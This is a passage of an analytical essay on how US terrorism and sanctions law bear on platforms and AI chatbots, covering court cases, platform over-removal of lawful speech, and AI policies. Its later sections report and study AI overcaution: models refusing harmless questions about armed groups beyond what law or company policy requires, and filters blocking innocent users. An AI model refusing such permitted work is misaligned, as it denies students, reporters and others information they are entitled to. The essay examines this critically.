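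Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, thought the majority had undervalued the speech at issue, which he described in a passage quoted by Liptak as "the communication and advocacy of political ideas". He would have allowed punishment for such speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group commit terrorism. He argued that a lesson in petitioning the UN is much harder to convert into weapons than money, which can pay for either a school or a rifle.

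Breyer also answered the point about legitimacy well. A famous professor who praises the PKK in a newspaper may do far more for its reputation than an obscure lawyer who teaches a class, yet the majority protects the professor. Roberts's concern about money is harder to dismiss, since a group that wins humanitarian funds might divert them. Breyer's test would have made things much easier for an AI company, which rarely wants to help with an attack, but under the majority's rule the company's good intentions are no defence.

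Lower courts have since had to decide when someone is acting independently. The closest case to AI is that of Thomas Osadzinski, a student in Chicago who wrote a computer script for copying and preserving Islamic State (ISIS) propaganda online. He shared it, with instructions, with people he believed were ISIS supporters, some of whom were undercover FBI staff. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction for attempting to provide material support, rejecting his argument that the First Amendment protected the script as independent advocacy. The case shows that software can count as support, but Osadzinski was willing to help ISIS and knew what the script was for.

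### Twitter v. Taamneh

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court took a much more forgiving view of technology companies. An ISIS gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, including Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 law that lets victims sue anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had let ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money.

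The Court dismissed the claim unanimously. According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court accepted that the family had adequately alleged the companies knew they played some part in ISIS's activities. But liability also required that the companies knowingly and substantially helped with the attack itself. They had offered ISIS the same service as everybody else, and their recommendation systems treated ISIS videos like any other content. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court saw the companies' conduct mostly as a failure to act, and it found no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communications service. Otherwise, it reasoned, any communications company that knew of wrongdoers on its service and failed to stop them could be liable for what they did.

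This reasoning does not settle how section 2339B applies to the same companies. The Court rejected the civil claim because helping ISIS in general was not helping with a particular attack, but section 2339B makes helping the organisation in general a crime. Douek points out in *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law* that the Court also stressed that the platforms had not meant to help ISIS, an intention the criminal statute does not require. She concludes that *Taamneh* gives companies little guidance or reassurance about the criminal law.

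A social network mostly carries what its users write, while a chatbot company's own system writes the answer, often for one person's circumstances. In both kinds of case, that also makes it harder for the company to describe its role as passive. Under *Taamneh*, a plaintiff who can prove a lot of either knowledge or assistance may need to prove less of the other. If a model helped an attacker choose a target and plan a route, the victims would have a stronger case than the Alassaf family did. The company could still reply that it offered everyone the same model and did not know what this user was planning.

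According to Douek, no court had decided by March 2025 how the criminal law applies when an FTO uses a social media service. Victims had raised the question in civil suits, but courts dismissed those suits on other grounds. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a case against Twitter in 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown that ISIS's accounts led directly to the attack that killed their relatives. The Second Circuit dismissed a case about Hamas's use of Facebook in 2019 because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

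A prosecutor could plausibly argue that a platform account is a "service". David Cole, the lawyer who had represented the Humanitarian Law Project, warned in 2012 that a platform might be guilty merely for letting an FTO keep an account. Douek thinks a court should find such a prosecution unconstitutional, because a platform open to everyone is very different from the individual training that the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to give. She also found no public sign that the government planned to prosecute a platform. A chatbot falls somewhere between these two examples, because it is open to nearly everyone, as a social network is, but can also teach one person at a time.

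### The same question from four users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to petition the United Nations on behalf of a displaced minority. Explaining the procedure and offering to draft the petition could be a crime, depending on who asked.

Suppose a student who has no contact with any armed group is writing about the Kurds for a university course. The company provides nothing to a foreign terrorist organisation by answering her, so it does not matter whether the answer is basic or highly specialised. The model may draft the whole petition for her, even if she says she admires the PKK. That would change if she said a PKK official had asked her to get the draft, because her help would no longer be independent and the company would be contributing to it.

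**An anonymous user** who gives no reason for asking might belong to a foreign terrorist organization (FTO). A company with hundreds of millions of users can assume that a few of them do, but that general awareness is not knowledge that this user does. The company can lawfully answer him as it would answer the student.

Suppose a user tells the model that he belongs to a designated foreign terrorist organisation and wants a petition for its political wing. If that is true, helping him would be close to what the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* wanted to do, since they also planned to teach members. But he might be joking, writing a novel or testing the model. Even a real member might want help for himself, such as with a complaint to a UN committee that prison guards tortured him. Advice on that complaint is not clearly support for the organisation. The AI company's liability would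 also depend on whether anyone there knew what he had written.

Suppose the company's staff have investigated an account and concluded that an FTO's press office runs it. If they leave it open and the model drafts the petition, the company is knowingly giving expert assistance to an FTO. Unlike export control law, section 2339B has no exclusion for published information, so it doesn't help the company that the UN publishes its procedures. Sanctions law would probably forbid the service too, since FTOs are generally also blocked persons. The safe course is to close the account, whatever the group was asking about.

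A company that made its model refuse this question would turn away many people like the student and get little legal benefit. Answering creates legal risk only when the company knows the answer is going to a designated foreign terrorist organization, and by then the company can close the account.

### Who knows what only the model has read?

The self-declared member has told the model who he is, but perhaps no employee will ever see the conversation. Section 2339B applies to a person who acts "knowingly", and a company counts as a person in American criminal law. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A model is neither an employee nor a legal person, so that rule does not clearly cover what users tell it.

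The company's best argument is that it does not know what a user typed merely because the text is on its server, just as a telephone company does not know what its customers say merely because their voices pass through its equipment. A prosecutor could reply that a telephone network does not respond to what people say, whereas the model used the man's membership in answering his question. But the crime requires proof of what a person knew, and that reply only describes how the software works.

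Singapore's highest court faced a similar question in 2020 in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made without human involvement. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. By that test, developers who trained a model months before the man logged in could not have known about him. But the decision does not bind American courts, and it concerned programs that always gave the same output for the same input, whereas developers of a language model can predict what it will do much less precisely.

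The company's position gets weaker once it adds a filter that looks for terrorist users. Suppose the filter marks the man's account as 97 percent likely to belong to an FTO member and puts it in a queue for review. If an employee reads the chat and confirms the finding, the company almost certainly knows he is a member. If nobody opens the queue for three months, a prosecutor could argue that the company built a system to find this kind of user and then ignored what it found. The company could answer that the score was only an estimate, and that such filters often wrongly flag journalists and researchers as militants.

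A company cannot safely avoid liability by making sure it never finds out who its users are, because American courts treat "wilful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described this as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A company that switched off a working filter because it kept finding accounts held by foreign terrorist organisations would fit that description well. A company that cannot read its business customers' chats because it promised not to store them has an innocent explanation for not knowing.

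Under the knowledge requirement, a company that monitors its users carefully will have to act more often, because it will learn more. But it will learn about particular accounts, so it can obey the law by investigating and closing those accounts, without stopping the model from discussing the PKK with everyone else.

### Is a model's answer protected speech?

If the First Amendment protects a model's answers, the government will find it harder to punish a company for them. American courts have not settled whether it does. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had been talking with a chatbot on Character.AI for months. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

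In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, allowed most of the suit to continue. She wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She left open the possibility of changing her mind as the case developed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. It does not bind other judges.

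The company's argument is plausible. People choose a model's training data, reward some kinds of answer and write its system instructions, so its answers partly express their choices. The Supreme Court has also protected video games as speech, even though their characters react to what the player does. But nobody at the company chose the particular sentences that Setzer read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

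Users' rights may be a firmer basis for protection than the company's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that Americans have a right to receive foreign political material, in that case communist propaganda sent by post. Douek cites the decision to show that restrictions on foreign speech also harm people in the United States who want to hear it. A student who asks a chatbot about the PKK's history has much the same interest, whether or not the model's output counts as expression.

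Even if courts gave generated text the same protection as human speech, a company could not advise an FTO. The lawyers in *Humanitarian Law Project* lost even though their words were unquestionably speech. Protection would matter more if a prosecutor tried to extend the statute to answers given to the public, perhaps by arguing that a model's sympathetic account of Hamas serves the group. *Humanitarian Law Project* suggests that the government could not punish a person for writing such an account independently. If generated text did not count as speech, a company's main defense would be that it had provided nothing to Hamas.

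### Section 230

Social media companies have another defence that AI companies may lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This law defeated the suit over Hamas's use of Facebook.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it would not help a company charged under section 2339A or 2339B. It matters when victims sue for damages, and then the main question is who provided the information. Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When a chatbot writes a new paragraph, the company that built and runs it seems at least partly responsible.

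The Supreme Court declined to rule on Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a suit over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos, because its decision in *Taamneh* suggested that the suit would fail anyway, according to SCOTUSblog. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can now generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content, and suggested that Section 230 would not protect such output. His remark has no legal force, but Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have also said that it should not cover generative AI. Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit.

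An AI company could still argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in its training data and in the user's prompt. That argument is convincing if a chatbot quotes a news article word for word or corrects the spelling in a user's letter, but much less so if a user asks in one line for a recruitment speech and the model writes five paragraphs. The company would then have to show, on the facts, that it did not knowingly give substantial help to an attack.

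## How much lawful speech did social platforms remove under these laws?

The total is unknown because social media companies don't report how many of the posts they delete as terrorist content were lawful, or how many they delete for legal reasons. But they have clearly deleted a large amount of speech that the law did not require them to delete. YouTube alone deleted hundreds of thousands of videos documenting human rights abuses in Syria and other countries. US law did not plainly require the deletion in any of the best-known cases.

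### Why companies delete more than they must

A platform that leaves up a video that might come from a group on the FTO list earns a tiny amount from advertising and runs a small risk of a criminal case. Deleting the video loses the company almost nothing, even if it was a news report. The risk is also hard to measure, because no court has decided whether an ordinary account is a "service" to a listed group. Douek argues that a cautious company will therefore delete whatever looks doubtful. Seth Kreimer, a law professor she cites, predicted this in 2006, calling online intermediaries "the weakest link" in protecting speech because they have so little reason to take a legal risk for any one user.

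Companies also rely on software to find such posts, and it often fails to distinguish praise for a group from news about it. Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when the forbidden material is rare. For example, if 10,000 out of 10 million posts promoted a listed group, a filter that removed 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest would take down 9,500 posts correctly and 99,900 by mistake.

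A company may knowingly accept more errors in a crisis. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered the certainty required for its software to hide a comment as hostile. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the threshold in the Palestinian territories fell from 80 percent to 25 percent.

Douek thinks nobody has both the power and a reason to correct this. Officials get more speech removed through companies' caution than they could lawfully order, so they have little reason to clarify the law. Companies would rather not publish their legal advice. A user has no First Amendment claim against a private company, and there is no government order to challenge.

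She compares platforms to the bookseller in *Smith v. California* (1959). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a careful bookseller would then sell only the books he had inspected. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the material support statute punishes only a company that knows whom it is serving. A platform that has never noticed a group's account is therefore safer than the bookseller was. The pressure to remove too much is probably greatest once a filter or a complaint has alerted the company to an account.

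### Removals linked to terrorism law

In September 2020, San Francisco State University planned an online discussion with Leila Khaled, who took part in aircraft hijackings in 1969 and 1970. She is associated with the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which is on the FTO list. Zoom refused to host the event, and that autumn it shut down several other events involving her.

Zoom cancelled the meeting even though its customer was a Californian university and Khaled was only a guest. Its representatives later said that "the current state of the law is not horribly clear" and that they did not know whether letting Khaled speak would be a service under the material support law. They also accepted that a court would have to read the law very aggressively to hold Zoom liable. Facebook and YouTube removed a livestream of the discussion too, but they cited their own content rules.

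Most large platforms have written such rules, and Meta's rest heavily on American lists. In October 2021 Sam Biddle of The Intercept published a leaked copy of Meta's list of dangerous individuals and organisations, which had more than 4,000 entries. Most of the names in its terrorism section came directly from the US government, and nearly 1,000 entries cited the SDGT list as their source.

Meta then barred users from praising the people and groups on the two American lists, though neither list requires this. *Humanitarian Law Project* left independent praise lawful, but Meta could still delete an American's praise of the PKK from her Facebook page. YouTube also bans content that praises violent extremist groups. Jillian York, a free-speech advocate, told Biddle that people who live where a listed group is also a political force need to discuss it with some nuance, and that Meta's policy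 did not let them.

Platforms can also remove lawful posts because they confuse a name with one on a list. In May 2021, during violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, Facebook removed or hid posts on Facebook and Instagram that mentioned the mosque, one of the holiest places in Islam. The company had confused the mosque with a listed organisation whose name includes "Al-Aqsa", and called this an "enforcement error". Palestinians lost a way to find news about the mosque during the violence.

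The largest documented loss was probably war footage from Syria. Syrians had been filming bombings and their aftermath for years, and their videos could closely resemble those of the Islamic State, with the same flags, weapons and bodies. In 2017 YouTube introduced software to find terrorist propaganda, which led it to delete hundreds of thousands of videos documenting abuses in Syria and similar places. YouTube restored some after activists complained. Such footage can be valuable evidence. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos of killings posted on social media.

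### What the reviews of Meta found

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. In 2021 it considered the case of an Egyptian user who had shared an Al Jazeera news report about a threat by Hamas's armed wing. Facebook had deleted the post and restored it only after the Board took up the case. The Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta treated Arabic and Hebrew posts fairly.

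In September 2022, BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, which Meta had hired it to produce. The report drew on Meta's rules, internal data and individual decisions during the fighting that May, and on interviews with Meta's staff and people affected. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users, and that its software flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate. Meta had also left up more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew than in Arabic. These differences arose partly because Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and because it sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the Palestinian dialect.

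BSR found unintentional bias, with different effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intentional bias. Douek notes that BSR attributed the unintentional bias partly to Meta's reading of its duties under the material support law. BSR also traced the Al-Aqsa mistake to a contractor who had worked from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. The contractor had misread what the list covered, but this is still unusually direct evidence that an official list led to the suppression of lawful speech.

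Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and said it would study six more. It rejected one, which asked it to fund public research into how platforms should reconcile counterterrorism law with their own policies. BSR also wanted Meta to state publicly what it thought the material support law required. Meta said legal advice was an important foundation for its policy but refused to release that advice, because it does not "direct or fund legal guidance for other companies". Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of the policy Meta considers legally required.

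Human Rights Watch asked users to send in evidence of censorship during the first two months of the 2023 war in Gaza. *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documented 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which Instagram or Facebook had deleted or suppressed content or restricted accounts. By Human Rights Watch's count, 1,049 concerned peaceful support for Palestinians and one concerned support for Israel. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeals system did not work. Human Rights Watch blamed Meta's dangerous organisations policy, including its use of US lists, as well as Meta's software, its erratic use of exceptions and its readiness to accept governments' requests.

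The 1,049-to-one ratio cannot measure bias, because Human Rights Watch collected complaints only from people who answered its appeal. It acknowledged that its sample might not reflect the overall pattern, and Meta replied that a thousand examples did not prove systemic censorship. Meta's objection is fair, but the study does show that the same kinds of mistake recurred after BSR had described them.

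Three of the Board's other decisions show how far Meta's rules extended beyond the law:

- In July 2021 it overturned the removal of an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK. Meta had in fact written guidance in 2017 that allowed discussion of prisoners' conditions, but had lost it for three years when it changed its review system.
- In September 2022 it overturned the removal of an Indian newspaper's Urdu post reporting that the Taliban planned to reopen schools for girls. A reviewer had already found that the post broke no rule, but it then sat in a queue for further review and Meta did not restore it. The Taliban were not even on the FTO list, so the material support law could hardly explain the removal.
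- In March 2024 it advised Meta to end its ban on calling anyone on its list "shaheed".

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", though speakers of several languages also use it for someone who died in an accident, an air raid or the line of duty. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to a listed person, even in a news report. The company told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board recommended that Meta remove these posts only if they also showed signs of violence, such as a picture of a weapon or a call to take up arms, or broke another rule. Meta accepted the main recommendation in July 2024.

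By then Meta had also built software to detect hostile speech in Hebrew and replaced its ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification". In 2023 it had started allowing more social and political discussion of listed groups, for example in connection with elections and peace agreements.

Meta's notice *Promotional Clip for Interview in Iraq* (2025) describes a later mistake. Meta deleted a clip from a television interview with Qais al-Khazali, a politician who leads an Iraqi militia, under its dangerous organisations policy, then admitted the error after the Board pointed it out. In August 2026, The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) covered a new count of 3,520 cases of suspended accounts, reduced visibility and other restrictions. Much of this evidence comes from campaigners. 7amleh (2026), a Palestinian digital rights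 group, has documented Meta's moderation over five years, but like Human Rights Watch it hears mainly from people with a grievance.

### The channels YouTube deleted under sanctions

YouTube's best-known recent deletions rested on sanctions law, not the material support statute. On September 4, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned three Palestinian human rights organisations: Al-Haq in the West Bank, and Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights in Gaza. According to JURIST's *Rights organizations condemn US sanctions on Palestinian human rights groups* (2025), he said he did so because they had joined the International Criminal Court's efforts to prosecute Israelis without Israel's consent. He used President Trump's order against the court, not either US terrorist list. Israel had designated Al-Haq a terrorist organisation in 2021, but the United States had not.

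YouTube deleted Al-Haq's channel on October 3, Al Mezan's on October 7, and the third group's at about the same time. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 deleted videos. They included an investigation into the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, testimony from Palestinians who said Israeli soldiers had tortured them, and a documentary about children killed on a beach. Mailchimp, an American newsletter service, had already deleted Al-Haq's account in September.

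YouTube confirmed to The Intercept that it had acted because of the sanctions. A spokesperson said that Google, its parent company, was committed to complying with "applicable sanctions and trade compliance laws". But YouTube had told Al-Haq that its "content violates our guidelines", and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights said it had received a similar explanation. These explanations misstated the reason for the removals, which supports Douek's point that companies hide the law's influence when they cite their own rules.

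YouTube left up the groups' videos where other channels had posted them, so it had limited three customers' access to its service but not what anyone else could show. Copies of some deleted videos also survived on Facebook, Vimeo and the Internet Archive. Many others seem to be unavailable anywhere, and nobody has a complete list of what YouTube removed.

None of the three channels appears to have returned. On October 14, 2026, the rights group Front Line Defenders said in *OPT/Israel* that the sanctions remained in force and that recorded testimonies had disappeared from YouTube. Coverage of the sanctions the following month did not report that any channel had been restored.

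YouTube had earlier closed the channel of Addameer, a Palestinian group that supports prisoners, after UK Lawyers for Israel wrote to the company about US sanctions. The Treasury had put Addameer on the SDGT list in June 2025, so in this case the United States did designate the group as terrorist. But Addameer was not an FTO, so this closure did not depend on the material support law either.

### Did the sanctions require YouTube to delete the videos?

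YouTube's lawyers had a serious argument, because all three groups were blocked persons, American companies may not provide services to blocked persons, and the government had already treated hosting as a service. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized the addresses of more than thirty websites linked to an Iranian state broadcasting body and an Iraqi militia, on the grounds that sanctioned owners were receiving "website and domain services" from American companies. The government also seized sites from the wrong people, since some of the outlets belonged to Iranian dissidents, according to Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026).

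The groups' supporters argue that Congress exempted information from sanctions. Katherine Gallagher of the Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal organisation, told The Intercept that the exemption expressly covered documents and videos. Her argument is much stronger for these films than for a chatbot's answers, because the films were finished works that anyone could already watch. YouTube could probably have left the old videos online while stopping the groups from uploading new ones or earning advertising money. A cautious lawyer might still object that maintaining the channel was a continuing service to its owner. YouTube could also have asked OFAC for guidance before deleting the archive.

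Judges had begun to doubt the legality of the sanctions on the ICC before YouTube acted. In July 2025, more than a month before Rubio listed the three groups, Judge Jesse Furman of the Southern District of New York ruled in *Rona v. Trump* (2025) that the sanctions order violated the plaintiffs' freedom of speech. But his ruling protected only those plaintiffs, who did not include YouTube.

On November 23, 2026, in a suit by Democracy for the Arab World Now and the Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, Furman widened an October order and made it permanent (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*). The government may no longer punish Americans for giving evidence to the ICC or sharing information with the three Palestinian groups. Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*, calls it the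 first ruling against these sanctions to protect every American.

The decision makes it harder to justify keeping the channels closed, but it may not settle the matter, because giving Al-Haq an account to publish from is different from sharing information with it. A higher court could also narrow the ruling. In May 2026, a trial judge blocked the sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on Palestinian rights. In June, an appeals court let the government enforce them again while it considered the case, according to JURIST's *US appeals court maintains sanctions on UN Palestine rights expert* (2026). On October 9, Rubio announced sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself, so American platforms may have to make the same choice about the court's videos.

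### Which removals were compulsory?

The cases differ a good deal once the statute behind each is clear.

| Removal | Law or policy involved | Was it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom's cancellation of events with Khaled, 2020 | Material support law | Arguably, but only on an aggressive reading |
| Facebook's and YouTube's removal of the same livestream, 2020 | Their own content rules | Company choice |
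| YouTube's deletion of Syrian war footage, from 2017 | Its own policy on terrorist content | Company choice |
| Meta's blocking of "Al-Aqsa", 2021 | A US list, misapplied | Company choice, made by mistake |
| Meta's bans on praise and "shaheed" | Its own policy, based partly on US lists | Company choice |
| YouTube's closure of Addameer's channel, 2025 | Sanctions, through the SDGT list | Arguably |
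| YouTube's closure of the three groups' channels, 2025 | Sanctions, through the order on the ICC | Arguably for the accounts, less so for the finished videos |

Terrorism law would come closest to requiring a removal if a company knew that an FTO itself ran the account. No criminal case has tested whether the law requires removal even then, and *Taamneh* concerned a different statute. Complaints about lost speech rarely involve such accounts, so a collection of complaints makes platforms look less careful than they are.

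### How much of this did the law cause?

Platforms have good reasons to remove terrorist material. Most users don't want to see beheadings, advertisers don't want to appear beside them, and politicians and victims' families have for years blamed social media companies for helping the Islamic State to recruit. Some propaganda also comes from governments. In July 2026 YouTube blocked or deleted 25 channels tied to people and organisations under sanctions that had taken part in Russia's information war against Ukraine, according to УНН's *YouTube заблокував і видалив ще 25 каналів, пов'язаних із російською пропагандою* (2026). Even a careful company will make mistakes that look absurd in isolation when it has so many posts to review.

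YouTube's history also suggests that the material support law alone explains little of what the site removed. In 2008 Senator Joe Lieberman asked YouTube to remove all videos that mentioned or featured Islamic terrorist organisations. YouTube declined, saying it defended everyone's right to express unpopular views. The law already contained the ban on "services" and "expert advice" by then, and the Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2010, but YouTube did not begin its mass removal of Syrian footage until 2017. Major advertisers had left the site that spring over extremist videos, so commercial pressure explains the removals at least as well.

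The best evidence for the law's influence comes from companies that dislike moderating speech. Rumble, a video site that courts people banned from other platforms, forbids support for groups that the United States or Canada has listed as terrorist. Truth Social, President Trump's platform, tells users that the law requires it to exclude content posted by terrorist organisations or on their behalf. Such companies have less to gain from looking respectable, so they likely have these rules at least partly because they believe the law requires them. They could be wrong about the law, and neither company's rules show how many lawful posts it deletes.

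The Center for Constitutional Rights offers an even better comparison for sanctions. In August 2026 it sued over the ICC order with the American Friends Service Committee (2026) and two other organisations, alleging that it had stopped reposting the three Palestinian groups' social media posts, even those unrelated to the court. The Center had represented Al-Haq in American courts and plainly wanted people to hear from it, so neither advertisers nor political sympathy can explain why it stopped. The plaintiffs were trying to show harm, and a judge would want to test their account. But the Center apparently found the risk too great, even though it had many lawyers and believed the exemption protected it.

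Douek calls the platforms' approach to terrorist content "somewhat overdetermined", meaning that several pressures push in the same direction. That seems right. Fear of sanctions clearly caused the 2025 closures, since Google gave that as its reason. The material support law probably influenced whom Meta put on its list and helped lead Zoom to cancel its events. It is much less likely to explain the number of lawful posts that platforms deleted, since most of those deletions depended on the companies' broad rules and crude software.

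Other countries' laws also make it harder to tell how much lawful speech platforms removed because of sanctions and terrorist designation law. Since June 2022, for example, platforms in the European Union have had to remove terrorist content within one hour of an authority's order, and most large companies prefer to apply one set of rules worldwide.

Researchers could learn much more from watching what platforms remove after the US government adds a group to its list than from collecting more complaints. The State Department designated Brazil's Comando Vermelho a foreign terrorist organization in the first half of 2026. If platforms began deleting ordinary Brazilian news and gossip about the gang soon afterwards, but not similar posts about unlisted gangs, the listing would be the likely cause.

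### From hosting to generating

YouTube closed Al-Haq's channel because Al-Haq, a listed group, was its customer. When a student asks a chatbot what Al-Haq found in Gaza, the student is the customer, and the AI company provides nothing to Al-Haq. The legal argument that made YouTube's decision defensible therefore applies to very few questions about listed groups, only those asked from an account held by the group or someone working with it.

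An AI company would then be in a worse position than YouTube, because its model writes the words itself. Drafting a press release for an FTO is more substantial help than letting the group post one it has already written.

A chatbot that searches the web falls in between. It may show the student a paragraph from one of Al-Haq's reports, which is a little like hosting because it passes on a blocked organisation's own words. But the report already exists, and the student, not Al-Haq, receives the service, so the information exemption should comfortably cover this. A company that filtered out every source on the SDN List would repeat Meta's mistake of using a list of people it may not serve to decide what people may read.

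AI companies face the same incentives as platforms. A company gains as little from one good answer about Hamas as a platform gains from one post, and it may fear the same bad press or prosecution if an answer goes wrong. It may also use filters triggered by names, and these may work worse in Arabic than in English. Modern language models interpret context much better than YouTube's software did in 2017, so they should be less likely to confuse a mosque with a militia. But a company can still train a capable model to avoid the subject of Hamas altogether.

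Answers that a chatbot withholds are harder to notice than videos that a platform removes. Al-Haq knew that its channel was gone, and The Intercept could count what was missing. When a chatbot declines to explain the PKK's history, there is no deleted explanation to count, and a student who asked may assume that the subject is off limits. But outsiders can test a chatbot in a way they could never test Meta's moderators, by asking it the same question a thousand times and changing only the name of the group.

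## Do AI models refuse more than the law requires?

Some AI models refuse political questions that neither American law nor their developers' published rules require them to refuse. It is much less clear whether terrorist designation law causes these refusals. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often models refuse when the country, person, language or user changes, but none compared groups that a government had listed as terrorist with groups it had not.

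### What the companies forbid

AI companies' written rules on terrorism are short and mostly concern what users do, not which subjects they ask about. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". The policies don't define terrorism, cite a government list or mention praise for armed groups.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from inciting, facilitating or promoting terrorism, and from providing "material support" for organisations or individuals associated with it. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The term "material support" comes from criminal law, but Anthropic applies it to more people, including anyone associated with violent extremism or "hateful behavior". For example, the ban would cover support for a neo-Nazi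 club in Ohio, which the State Department could not designate as a foreign terrorist organisation (FTO) because the club is not foreign.

In June 2024 Anthropic instead told users not to "depict support" for such organisations. Taken literally, that would have barred a novelist from writing a scene where a character gives money to the IRA. The current wording restricts less lawful speech because it covers help that reaches a real group, though Anthropic still bans promoting terrorism.

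Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism". Google can make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. 9to5Google noted that Google gave no further detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such exception for terrorism, but they have less need for one because they ban conduct rather than a topic.

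Meta's policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, gives "violence or terrorism" as an example of illegal use. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a looser policy in 2025 that mostly told users to obey the law and not to harm people. None of the five companies ties its ban to a government list, though Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram rely heavily on US government lists.

A student who asks why many Palestinians voted for Hamas in 2006 therefore breaks none of these rules. A model that refuses to answer her is stricter than either the law or the company's policy requires.

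In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told models not to praise or directly aid violent extremist groups, but allowed factual and critical discussion of them. It also told models to obey the law and, by default, to take an objective point of view. The ban on praise goes further than US law, which lets people praise a listed group if they act independently of it, so an OpenAI model that refuses to write an admiring poem about the PKK is following company policy rather than a legal duty.

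The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats a needless refusal as a real drawback rather than a safe default. It instructs Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message before deciding how to answer, and to give balanced information in neutral terms on contested political subjects. That approach suits questions about armed groups well, since nearly everyone who asks about the PKK is a student, a reporter or just curious.

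### How a narrow rule becomes a broad refusal

A developer can write a narrow rule and still end up with a model that refuses broadly, because the model learns largely from examples. Suppose the training examples include 500 requests for Hamas propaganda, which the model should refuse, and 20 neutral questions about Hamas, which it should answer. A model that refuses whenever it sees the name "Hamas" will be right on 96 percent of these examples, but it will also refuse a history student who asks a neutral question about the group.

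The developer can fix this by adding many more harmless questions about Hamas. But someone has to notice the problem first, which is more likely for Hamas than for a gang in Ecuador.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing the name of the group a request targets can change whether a model refuses. They wrote 800 templates for hateful requests, such as a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve health care. They filled in each template with 41 groups defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and sent the 32,800 prompts to versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama. The models generally refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim than when it was American, French or Taoist. These results make it plausible that the name of an armed group also affects a model's answer to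 a harmless question, but they don't measure over-refusal, because a model should have refused all of these requests.

A filter can also block a harmless request before the model answers. Anthropic tells users that its real-time safeguards may stop some outputs and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so it evidently expects to block some users who have done nothing wrong.

Sometimes the rule itself is too broad. Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content, which no law required, because it did not know how AI would affect elections. Its August 2025 *Usage policy update* acknowledged complaints that the ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, and narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses.

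### Refusals, errors and omissions

Anyone who counts refusals has to decide what counts as one. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They distinguished three kinds of refusal:

- an error message in place of an answer
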